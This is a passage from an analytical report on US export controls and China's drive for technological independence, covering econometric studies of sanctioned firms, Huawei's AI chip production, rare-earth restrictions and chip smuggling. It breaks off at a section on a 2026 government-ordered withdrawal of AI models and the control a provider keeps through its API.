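Neither high cost nor visibility prevented exit in the satellite and Indian cases. The Indian government and the French manufacturer both announced what they were doing. Visibility deters only if the overseer can still punish what it sees, as the Danish tax office could. Washington could do little more to India's nuclear industry after cutting off supply, but it could act against the French satellites through an American parts maker.

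South Korea and India both faced expensive alternatives and suppliers who disapproved of what they were doing. The clearest difference is that South Korea still had its supplies, and an alliance, when Washington made its threat. India had tested its device before the suppliers acted, and by 1978 it could get American fuel only by opening every site to inspectors, which would have meant giving up the option of a bomb. The table has only seven rows, and they differ in many ways, so it can't prove that this decided the outcome. It does suggest that an overseer has more influence while threatening a cut-off than after carrying one out.

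## Do export controls make the target innovate more?

Much of the disagreement between Huang and McGuire depends on whether companies that lose American technology develop more of their own. Economists can now measure this because Washington has imposed controls on China, not just threatened them. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said in 2024 that "export controls are working" and that Chinese technology was years behind. A year later René Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, said such controls force "other ecosystems to grow up". *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes both and uses an older rule to test whether controls increase innovation.

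Huawei's spending on research and development (R&D) doesn't show whether export controls made it innovate more. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put the company on the *Entity List*, a blacklist of companies and other organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. In most cases the department presumes that it will refuse the licence. Huawei spent 101.5bn yuan on R&D in 2018 and 161.5bn in 2022, according to Hayakawa and Yang's *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025). Growth slowed from 19% a year in the three years to 2018 to 12% a year over the next four. Without the blacklist, spending might have grown faster, or it might have stalled.

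### Difference-in-differences

Economists usually handle this problem by comparing changes in two groups, a method they call *difference-in-differences*. Suppose that firms hit by a control filed 12 patents a year before it and 20 a year afterwards, while similar firms that escaped the control went from 8 to 11. The estimated effect of the control is the extra growth in the first group:

**(20 − 12) − (11 − 8) = 5 patents a year**

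The method assumes that, without the export control, both groups would have grown by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. A good match makes the assumption more plausible, but it doesn't rule out some other event that affected only one group when the control took effect.

### The 2007 rule on military uses

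In June 2007 the Commerce Department began to require licences for certain goods with civilian uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were going to a military use in China. The department's draft a year earlier had covered 77 classes of product. After public comments, officials considered each class's military value, how much of it the US exported and whether other countries sold it, and cut the list to 59.

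Liu and colleagues use those 18 classes to define their comparison group. They follow Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007, and compare them with firms that had imported only products from the 18 classes. American officials had considered controlling both sets of products, so the two groups of importers should be more alike than, say, chip importers and shoe importers.

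The rule cut the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the US by 89.5% in value, relative to the comparison group. Many American exporters, especially small ones, couldn't tell which Chinese customers had military ties and stopped selling to avoid the risk. The firms didn't make up the loss elsewhere, since their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4%.

Meanwhile their R&D spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and the number of inventors named on their patents by 30.4%. The increase in patenting lasted until at least 2013, when the data end. Patents related to the controlled products rose by 65.1% and other patents by 41.6%. Because the firms had far more of these other patents to begin with, most of the additional patents were not directly related to the controlled products. The firms also shrank slightly, with sales falling by 3.4% and capital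 by 5.7%.

Chinese companies that made the controlled products and sold them to the affected firms filed 361% more related patent applications. That increase was from a very low base, from about 0.02 applications per supplier a year to about 0.09. In a typical year before the rule, about 2% of these suppliers applied for a related patent, and the rule raised that share by 4.4 percentage points.

The suppliers' R&D spending and total patents didn't rise detectably, so the suppliers may have moved existing researchers onto the controlled products instead of doing more research overall. That would still help China replace American goods, though other work would suffer.

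The way Liu and colleagues identify suppliers could also exaggerate the effect. Their records of who sold to whom begin in 2014, so they assume that the same companies were suppliers before 2007. A company that developed a substitute in 2009 and won customers with it would be in those records, but one that tried and failed probably wouldn't.

The results for the importing firms are more robust, but they also depend somewhat on the method. When Liu and colleagues match each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, the rise in patents remains clear but the rise in R&D spending does not. With another method, which needs complete data for every year, the rise in total patents also becomes uncertain, so the rise in related patents is the only result that holds in every version.

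China's own policy is harder to rule out as a cause. In 2006 China began a fifteen-year plan to build up domestic technology. If the plan favoured the same militarily useful products that the United States kept under export control, Chinese government funding caused some of the apparent effect of the American rule.

### Firms on the blacklist

Studies of the Entity List have less consistent results. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), compares Chinese firms that the US blacklisted between 2013 and 2019 with other firms, matching each one to a firm in the same sector with a similar patenting record. Blacklisted firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than the comparison group. The fall is 14.0% when patents are weighted by how often later inventors cited them, so the patents that blacklisted firms did file were also somewhat weaker on average.

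The whole decline in patenting came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the US. These firms did less joint work with Americans after the listing. Blacklisted firms without such ties patented no less than before, and by one measure they patented more. Patenting fell less at firms that already held many patents and at firms in sectors where China was already close to the American level. Being cut off seems to do the most damage to firms that are still learning from the country that cuts them off.

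Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, study the finances of blacklisted firms. They work at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. In their sample of 149 firms, blacklisting reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%. The reduction in revenue grew from 35% in the first year to 82% by the fifth. The firms seem to have shrunk without failing, since their solvency, a measure of how well they can cover their debts, didn't change significantly.

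The sample makes that last result less informative than it looks. Albertson and colleagues started with 1,227 blacklisted Chinese entities but had enough data on only 149. They also required three years of accounts after the listing, which excluded any firm that collapsed in the second year. They acknowledge that this biases the results towards survivors.

Other researchers find that blacklisted firms innovate more. Using data on companies traded on Chinese stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025) report in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* that blacklisting raised patent applications by about 66%. (They read that figure directly from a logarithmic estimate, and the usual conversion to a percentage would give about 94%.) The effect grew for two years after the year of blacklisting and then weakened. Several earlier studies of Chinese companies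 also found more patents or a higher ratio of R&D to assets.

Hayakawa and Yang doubt that these higher ratios reflect more research. They also study companies traded on Chinese exchanges, but they match each blacklisted company with a similar one that was not blacklisted. They find no significant change in R&D spending. Total assets fell by about 6% in the year of blacklisting, though a second method showed no clear fall. If a company's assets shrink while its R&D spending stays the same, its ratio of R&D to assets rises. A 36% fall in assets, as in Albertson and colleagues' sample, would raise the ratio by 56% without any increase in research.

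### Why the studies disagree

The table sets the five studies side by side.

| Study | Control | Comparison group | Effect on innovation | Effect on the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 rule on goods | Importers of goods the rule left out | R&D +49%, patents +41% | Sales −3% |
| Cao and colleagues | Blacklist, 2013–19 | Similar firms in the same sector | Patents −10% | Not studied |
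| Zhang and colleagues | Blacklist, 2018–22 | Other traded companies | Patents +66% or more | Not studied |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Blacklist, 2018–22 | Similar traded companies | R&D unchanged | Assets −6% |
| Albertson and colleagues | Blacklist, mostly since 2018 | Similar firms | Not studied | Revenue −58% |

The two kinds of control differ greatly in severity, which probably explains much of the gap between the findings of the first and second studies. A firm under the 2007 rule lost some imported parts but could still buy everything else from the US, work with American researchers and keep nearly all its customers. It had a reason to innovate and the money to do it. A blacklisted firm needs a licence for almost anything American. It may have a stronger reason to innovate, but if it loses half its revenue, it will struggle to pay for the research.

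Cao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both count the patents of blacklisted firms, so severity can't explain why they get opposite results. Their comparison groups are a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues compare only 30 blacklisted companies, in fields such as chips, software and aerospace, with publicly traded companies from almost every industry. Chinese chip and software companies may have been increasing their patenting faster than companies such as food producers for reasons unrelated to the blacklist. The rise in patents that Zhang and colleagues find also begins in the year of the listing, which leaves little time for new research to produce inventions. I put more weight on the two studies that match blacklisted firms with similar ones, both of which find no overall increase.

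That doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues' result. Publicly traded companies can raise money more easily than others, so they may have been better able to respond. Timing could also matter. Hayakawa and Yang follow companies for only a year after blacklisting, before the effect in Zhang and colleagues' study peaks, and Cao and colleagues had few years of data on the many firms blacklisted from 2018. Beijing also gave more help in the later period. Hayakawa and Yang find that government subsidies to blacklisted companies rose by about 23%, with the increase concentrated among those facing the strictest licensing policy.

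The type of patent counted matters less than it might seem. Liu and colleagues count applications in China, including "utility" patents, which protect smaller inventions and are examined less strictly. Cao and colleagues exclude utility patents. They also count foreign applications separately and find that blacklisted firms file significantly fewer of them. A firm that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to patent abroad, so part of that fall could reflect lost sales rather than a decline in inventiveness. But Cao and colleagues' main count, which includes patents that firms filed only in China, also fell.

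The studies agree most about the target's suppliers. Liu and colleagues found more related patents among Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods. Cao and colleagues, using different data and a different control, found that patenting rose modestly in the fields that supply technology to the blacklisted firms' fields, but fell in the fields that use the blacklisted firms' technology. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that blacklisted firms replaced American suppliers by forming new links with Chinese ones. Suppliers in third countries that already sold to the blacklisted firms also earned more.

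Whether a control makes the target innovate more depends partly on who the target is. If Washington wants to weaken one company, blacklisting it seems to work, at least for several years. Blacklisting seems less suited to keeping China as a whole dependent, because some of what the company loses goes to Chinese suppliers, whose products other Chinese customers will also be able to buy. That lowers the cost of leaving (C in the decision rule) for companies the control didn't target.

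Difference-in-differences leaves out the effect that critics of the controls care about most. If a cut-off also alarms companies that aren't on the blacklist, they will do more research to protect themselves. The method subtracts whatever the comparison group does, so it would show no effect even if the whole country had responded equally. Hayakawa and Yang mention a similar possibility as one explanation for their own result. The 2007 study has the same limitation, so it could understate the national response. None of these studies can measure the controls' total effect on Chinese innovation.

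### Losses among American suppliers

Crosignani and colleagues' results support Huang's complaint that the controls cost American companies revenue. When a Chinese customer joined one of the US control lists, its American suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% more than expected from market movements. The loss in market value averaged $857m per supplier and totalled $130bn, somewhat less than the Federal Reserve estimate that the Internet Governance Project cites. Suppliers' revenue, profitability, employment and bank borrowing also fell.

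The suppliers cut back on Chinese customers more than the law required. They became 50 to 75 percent more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that weren't on any list, and formed fewer new ones. They may have feared that other Chinese firms would pass the goods on, or expected further controls. Over the next three years they didn't find enough customers elsewhere to make up for the lost business. A Chinese firm that has done nothing to attract Washington's attention therefore has good reason to think it is more likely to lose an American supplier than the official list suggests.

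None of this shows that American companies did less research. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares R&D at 30 leading chip companies from the US and allied countries. In the two years after Huawei's listing in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both raised their R&D by about 30% compared with the previous two years. After the controls on advanced chips in October 2022, affected companies raised theirs by 68% and the others by 27%.

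The 2022 controls applied to AI chips and the machines that make them, so the affected companies were the ones that gained most from the AI boom that began around the same time. This clearly violates the assumption behind difference-in-differences, as CSIS in effect recognises, so the result for 2022 doesn't show that losing Chinese customers made Nvidia and its peers more inventive. The result for 2019 is less distorted and suggests that losing one very large customer didn't reduce research much, though American companies might still have done more with the Chinese revenue.

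### China's restrictions on rare earths

China has also imposed export controls. In 2010, after a territorial dispute with Japan, it tightened its limits on exports of *rare earths*, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and catalysts, usually in tiny amounts. China was then almost the world's only supplier. World prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their previous level and stayed high for about five years, until China relaxed the limits after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

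*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) compares industries that rely heavily on rare earths with industries that rely on them less. Outside China, patents for using rare earths more efficiently, or for doing without them, rose faster than patenting in general. Toyota, Honda and Tesla were among the carmakers that announced such work. Exports also grew faster in industries outside China that relied more on rare earths. An industry one standard deviation more exposed than average gained about 0.35 percentage points of export growth a year, or nearly 3% over eight years. Similar industries in China, where rare earths were still plentiful, had no such gain.

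China's restriction on rare earths backfired because they are hard to replace. A manufacturer that can easily switch to another material does so and has little need to invent anything, but one that can't switch has more reason to find ways to use less when the price rises. Alfaro and colleagues build a model of world trade around this idea. In their model, the restriction causes other countries considerable losses if technology stays fixed, but nearly all of that loss disappears once companies can respond by inventing.

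Even so, the inventions didn't end other countries' dependence on China, which still processes about 90% of the world's rare earths. In April 2025 it again restricted exports of six of them, along with magnets. Companies had learned to use less of the material, which made a cut-off less harmful (a lower L in the decision rule), but they hadn't built a comparable supply of their own. A control can therefore lead its target to innovate a great deal and still leave it dependent on the overseer.

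### What patents don't measure

A patent shows that someone described an invention and thought it worth protecting, but not that the invention works in a factory at a reasonable price. The leading chipmaker owes much of its lead to knowing how to run hundreds of steps with few defects, and companies tend to keep that knowledge secret. A firm that sells to the military may have further reasons not to publish.

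Patent counts can also rise without more invention. For years Chinese local governments paid companies to apply for patents, and a company under sanctions might file more of them to attract state support. Liu and colleagues partly address this by counting only applications that the patent office later granted, which have to be new by world standards. That count also rose after 2007, which makes simple copying an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't measure how valuable the inventions were.

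R&D spending has a different weakness. Suppose a Chinese company spends three years and a lot of money developing a component that it used to buy from a supplier in Texas. Its R&D spending rises, and so do its patents if its design differs enough from the American one. Yet it has roughly the same component as before, at a higher price. For the company, much of that R&D is the cost of leaving its American supplier, so higher spending can simply reflect how expensive the component is to replace.

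Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting gains in technology or productivity. In their data, the firms' imports of controlled goods fell by more than half but their sales fell by only 3.4%, so they evidently found some way to manage. They may have used Chinese substitutes or redesigned their products, or the missing goods may not have been very important to them.

### From mixed goods to the most advanced chips

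The 59 product classes covered electrical equipment and machinery, including some semiconductors. They made up about 6% of China's imports from the US before the rule. Chinese companies could learn to make many of these goods and could buy foreign machines to do so. The rule also let some Chinese customers qualify for advance approval, although few met the conditions.

The most advanced AI chips are different because making them requires ASML's lithography machines, and Washington's controls now extend to chipmaking equipment. After 2007, a Chinese supplier whose customers lost their American source could invest in the machines to serve them. A Chinese chipmaker today has far more such customers, but the controls also restrict the machines it would need. Crosignani and colleagues describe how China at first got around the American controls by buying more from ASML, until the Dutch government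 restricted those sales several years later under American pressure.

Cao and colleagues also found that firms in sectors close to the American level lost the fewest patents, which suggests a weaker response where China is further behind. McGuire's comparison puts Chinese AI chips far behind American ones, unlike the conditions in which the 2007 rule produced so much innovation at so little cost.

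Other differences suggest a stronger response. In the 2007 study, private companies did most of the additional innovating. Today the Chinese state is also pushing companies towards substitutes, and an AI chip matters far more to its buyer than most of the goods on the 2007 list did. The rare earth case suggests that a shortage of advanced chips would also lead AI developers to look for methods that need fewer, because they can't easily replace the chips with anything else. Such methods would help Chinese developers compete even if Chinese factories made no progress, and would probably appear in published models sooner than in patents.

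The 2007 study therefore supports Huang more on the direction of the effect than on its size. It gives good reason to expect that Chinese makers of chips and chipmaking equipment will do more research on whatever Washington forbids, but it doesn't show whether that research will succeed on a much harder problem. The number and performance of the working chips Huawei can deliver are better evidence of that than any count of its patents.

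## How far China's own AI chips have replaced American ones

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei put off selling them abroad because Chinese customers already wanted more than it could make. Huang has warned of a competitor like this. But as McGuire argues, Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in the same year, and each does several times as much work as a Huawei chip.

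How far China has replaced American chips depends on the measure. Chinese suppliers have taken over much of their home market, but they produce little computing power by American standards. Measured by the work Chinese chips can do, replacement is further along than in computing power produced but less far along than in market share.

### From the 2014 programme to the H200 stalemate

China's government began its largest effort to build a chip industry in 2014 and 2015, aiming to supply 70% of the country's chips from domestic factories by the end of 2025. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* estimates that public spending on the effort has reached about $150bn and that the domestic share was about 30% in 2025.

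| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014–15 | China starts its chip programme |
| October 2022 | The US bans sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100 or better, and restricts chipmaking equipment |
| December 2024 | The US restricts sales of the fast memory that AI chips need |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20, and sales stop |
| Summer 2025 | The US lets H20 sales resume, but Beijing turns against the chip |
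| December 2025 | President Trump says he will allow sales of the stronger H200 |
| January 2026 | The US begins to review H200 licences case by case |
| July 2026 | An American official says H200 deliveries have begun, in very small numbers |
| November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed chips to China |

H20 sales to China stopped and resumed as part of a wider trade dispute. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) describes the April licence rule as a bargaining chip in the tariff dispute. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said Washington had to resume sales to restart Chinese shipments of key materials. Chinese buyers therefore had little reason to think that the next permission would last.

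Nvidia sold few H200 chips to China for months after it received permission. Washington approved ten Chinese companies as customers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports. Nvidia then sold $2.4bn of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That was about 2% of the $107.6bn that Nvidia earned from data centres worldwide that quarter. In November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, announced that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips, but she didn't explain why.

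About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were meanwhile sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 calculates about as fast as Nvidia's older H100 but has better memory. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, so Beijing was keeping out Nvidia chips equivalent to about two thirds of a year's production by China's leading supplier.

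### Who sells chips in China

Two forecasts for 2026 differ widely on Chinese suppliers' share of their home market. The bank Morgan Stanley, in a May report cited in The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*, forecast that Huawei would take 62% of the domestic market and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, 14%. The article adds that Nvidia's share has effectively fallen to zero. The research firm TrendForce, cited by CSIS, expected all Chinese suppliers together to reach only 50%. The two firms may define the market differently. If Morgan Stanley counted only Chinese-made chips, for example, Huawei's share of all AI chips sold in China would be much lower than 62%.

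Nvidia's sales in the autumn also make "zero" look premature, since Chinese companies evidently still wanted its chips. Huawei expects about $12bn from AI chips in 2026, an average of $3bn a quarter. If those sales are spread evenly, Nvidia sold nearly as much in China as Huawei did in the one quarter when licensed chips got through.

Market share can also rise when production doesn't. Suppose China buys 80 American chips and 20 Chinese ones in a year. If the American supply falls to 20 the next year and Chinese factories still make 20, the Chinese share rises from 20% to 50%, but the country buys 60 fewer chips.

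These shares exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ByteDance's project in Malaysia has the computing power of roughly 90,000 H100s, more than researchers attribute to one of the largest AI data centres in China.

### How much computing power China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce computing power equal to 880,000 H100s in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). The estimate multiplies the number of chips by the performance of each. Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the extremes of the estimate.

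This is close to what McGuire predicted, though Huawei has made more chips than he thought likely. His middle case was 400,000 chips in 2025 and 1 million in 2026, and his generous case was double that. Epoch AI now estimates 800,000 and 1.5 million.

Many of those chips contain foreign parts. An AI processor needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside it that supply data fast enough to keep it working. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in large numbers. The table gives Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's output in 2026.

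| Huawei chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

A third of the chips use foreign memory. They provide about two fifths of the computing power because most of them are 910Cs, which calculate faster than the 950s. Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the American restrictions of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

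The processors themselves are also partly foreign. McGuire says Taiwan's TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend *dies*, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, in 2023 and 2024. A 910C needs two dies and the older 910B needs one. According to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips and 600,000 910B chips by the end of March 2026. Those chips needed about 2.4 million dies, so TSMC could in principle have made all the dies. It is uncertain how many came from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

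For the 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC. The export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process fits about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei's growth so far is therefore weak evidence that China can do without foreign suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it can use only Chinese HBM.

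### The Horinger data centre

Cottier and Bye studied a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, to see what this production amounts to in one place. They used satellite images to identify the cooling units on the roofs, then calculated how much heat the buildings could remove and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the mix of chips it was selling about four months before the building opened.

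Cottier and Bye estimate that the three AI buildings operating at Horinger hold the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power. After a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The training run of 10²⁷ operations in the earlier example would take 100 days on 290,000 chips. Horinger would need almost a year for it and Colossus 2 less than four weeks, if their chips worked as efficiently as in that example.

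Comparing the largest sites would exaggerate the national gap if China spread its chips more widely. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity have differed 15-fold. Its own building-by-building count found more than 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China and 56 in the US. So China has over two fifths as much capacity as the US in buildings and power, while Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia. That suggests China is mainly short of chips, and has room to install many more if it can make or buy them.

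### What the chips can do

These figures all rely on chips' rated speeds, which overstate how well Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's in practice. A 910C is rated at about three quarters of the speed of an H100, but DeepSeek's researchers got about 60% in practice, according to McGuire. Huawei's programming platform, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so developers have more trouble making full use of Huawei's chips.

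Training a model demands more of chips than running one, because thousands of them have to work in step for weeks and a fault in one can hold up the others. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips and could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. SemiAnalysis says that DeepSeek also relied mainly on Western chips at that stage for *inference*, which means running a finished model for users.

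Inference is easier to move to Chinese chips, since an operator can divide users' requests among many small groups of chips. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). "Substantial" could mean a tenth of the traffic or most of it, and a Chinese company currently has reasons to praise Chinese chips. Still, serving paying customers tests the chips better than running a benchmark does.

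The 950's design suits inference, which has two stages. In *prefill*, the model processes the user's whole request at once, which takes a lot of calculation but puts less strain on memory. In *decode*, it writes the answer one token at a time, reading its parameters from memory each time. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and gave it slower memory, saving its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode better.

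Chinese chips may not be expensive for decode, where memory bandwidth often matters more than calculation speed. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The cost and quality penalties for leaving (C and d in the decision rule) could therefore be fairly low for a company that mostly runs models, provided that Huawei has chips to sell it and the software works, but they remain high for a company that wants to train the best model in the world.

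There is some evidence of training on Chinese chips too. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, also describes Chinese chips as beginning to power training runs. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will still prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

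### Did the controls cause the switch?

Before 2022, Beijing had spent decades pressing Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. CSIS calls the results disappointing and says this was because foreign chips generally performed better. Chinese suppliers of chipmaking equipment had 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened and 35% in 2025, exceeding the government's target of 30%. CSIS attributes the increase to the controls, which made customers fear losing foreign supplies.

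Timing alone can't prove that, because the Chinese government also pushed harder in these years. In 2024 it reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. It later required chip factories to buy half their new equipment from Chinese suppliers. Chinese equipment was also improving, though mostly for older types of chip. But Beijing had been offering subsidies and urging companies to buy Chinese since 2014 without persuading many of them, and the threat of a cut-off was the biggest new factor. I find CSIS's explanation convincing for companies. The cause is simpler for AI chips, because Washington banned the sale of the better ones to China.

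Beijing seems to be rationing American chips, letting in enough to relieve the worst shortages but too few for customers to do without Huawei. If refusing the H20 was a tactic to get better chips, as McGuire thought, it worked, yet Beijing kept out most of the better H200s too. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 each, and CSIS quotes guidance to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary". Beijing could still be acting partly for tactical reasons, perhaps to get Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but turning away the equivalent of two thirds of Huawei's annual output during a shortage is a large sacrifice for a bargaining tactic.

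So relaxing the controls did not remove the Chinese government's wish for independence, which goes back at least to the 2014 programme. The controls had given companies a reason to go along with a policy they had long avoided.

Chinese AI developers have already done some of the work of switching. DeepSeek spent months rewriting its core code for Huawei's CANN software, according to The Next Web, and would not recover that time by returning to Nvidia. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei can catch up this decade, but thinks such work could be self-reinforcing, because developers who can't get Nvidia's chips find faults in Huawei's software that Huawei can then fix. The software may improve more slowly than Nvidia's did because Cambricon, Alibaba and others each have their own designs, and developers may have to support several platforms at once.

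### Doing more with fewer chips

The shortage also gives Chinese developers a reason to get more from each chip. SemiAnalysis mentions two methods these developers have adopted for inference. One is to serve users in large batches, so that a chip reads the model's parameters from memory once for many requests instead of once for each. The other is to run prefill and decode on separate chips, which lets an operator use hardware suited to each stage.

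More efficient methods probably help explain why Chinese AI models are closer in performance to their American counterparts than Chinese chips are. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, even though the US had far more chips and better ones. But developers can use these methods on any hardware, so they reduce the number of chips China needs overall rather than replacing American ones.

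American technology also helped keep the gap narrow. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the narrow gap to smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented just outside China, and the outputs of American models, which Chinese developers used to train their own. He writes that Washington and the American AI companies acted against all three in November 2026, and he suggests that the American lead is growing from between three and six months to about nine. If the lead does grow, leaks in the controls partly explain the earlier narrow gap, and efficient algorithms mattered less than they seemed to.

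### The scale of smuggling

The largest known illicit supply is parts for Huawei. The dies from TSMC could have gone into well over a million chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory will support at least 80,000 chips in 2026, plus some of the 430,000 910Cs. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply to it, Epoch AI calculates that it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling that much would cost more than $40bn, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

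Finished Nvidia chips are harder to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington must require suppliers to identify their customers if it wants to know how China gets around the rules. The article also expresses hope that the government has a credible secret estimate.

Prosecutors have brought few cases compared with the likely scale of smuggling. The most prominent is against a co-founder of Super Micro, who was charged in March 2026. American officials had been investigating Megaspeed, a former Nvidia partner, since 2024 and said in November 2026 that they would continue, according to headlines in Caixin. Singapore decided not to prosecute a former Megaspeed executive but barred the person from entering the country.

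Smuggling undermines the delay that McGuire wants, because every smuggled chip adds to China's computing power. But it doesn't make China independent of American chips. A company that uses smuggled Nvidia chips keeps its code on CUDA and has to rely on smuggling again to get the next generation.

### Delay, independence and leverage

The controls have probably deprived China of a great deal of computing power. McGuire says Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese buyers had taken only 10 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would have received 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what Huawei will make. Beijing's own refusals of Nvidia chips account for part of the shortfall. Huawei expects to ship a chip close to Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 itself. Chinese AI models have lagged by only months.

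In the process, Washington has lost most of its leverage over sales of finished chips, which Beijing already turns away. It still has leverage over chipmaking machines, memory and the overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China is much less dependent on Nvidia than in 2022, but its chip industry still depends on foreign suppliers for some of what it can't yet make.

The figures for 2027 and 2028 will be more informative than those so far, because the stockpile of foreign memory should be gone by then. The most important figure will be how much HBM CXMT makes. Epoch AI uses a forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If that forecast is right, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents from Chinese HBM in 2028, barely more than it makes from all sources today. If it makes several million,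 the controls will have delayed China less than McGuire thinks. SMIC's output matters nearly as much, since Huawei can't count on another three million dies from TSMC.

How much China's own chips weaken the export controls by 2030 may depend on what the controls are for. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case for China, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. The US would probably still have a large lead, because Nvidia would be so far ahead by then. But Huawei's output would be more than half of what Nvidia is making in 2026, and enough to train models far stronger than today's without any American chips.

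Beijing's handling of the H200s in Hong Kong could provide an earlier sign of how far substitution has gone. If the stockpile of foreign memory runs out and Huawei's deliveries fall, Beijing will have to either admit the American chips or leave its AI companies short. Admitting them would show that Chinese chips had replaced American ones only as far as the stockpile allowed.

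## Did the June 2026 shutdown push users to open-weight models?

A Chinese company that loses access to Nvidia's chips needs years to replace them, but a software company that loses an AI model can often switch to another the same day. If control drives users away, the effect should appear sooner with models than with chips. In June 2026 the US government's order led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for 18 days, and use of open-weight models grew a lot that month. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026), drawing on a report by the news agency AFP, linked the two, but the usage data mostly point to other causes. Use of open-weight models was already growing before the order, and they cost far less.

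### What a provider can do through an API

When a model runs only on its provider's servers, the provider can log every request, refuse some, suspend accounts, and correct a fault for all users at once.

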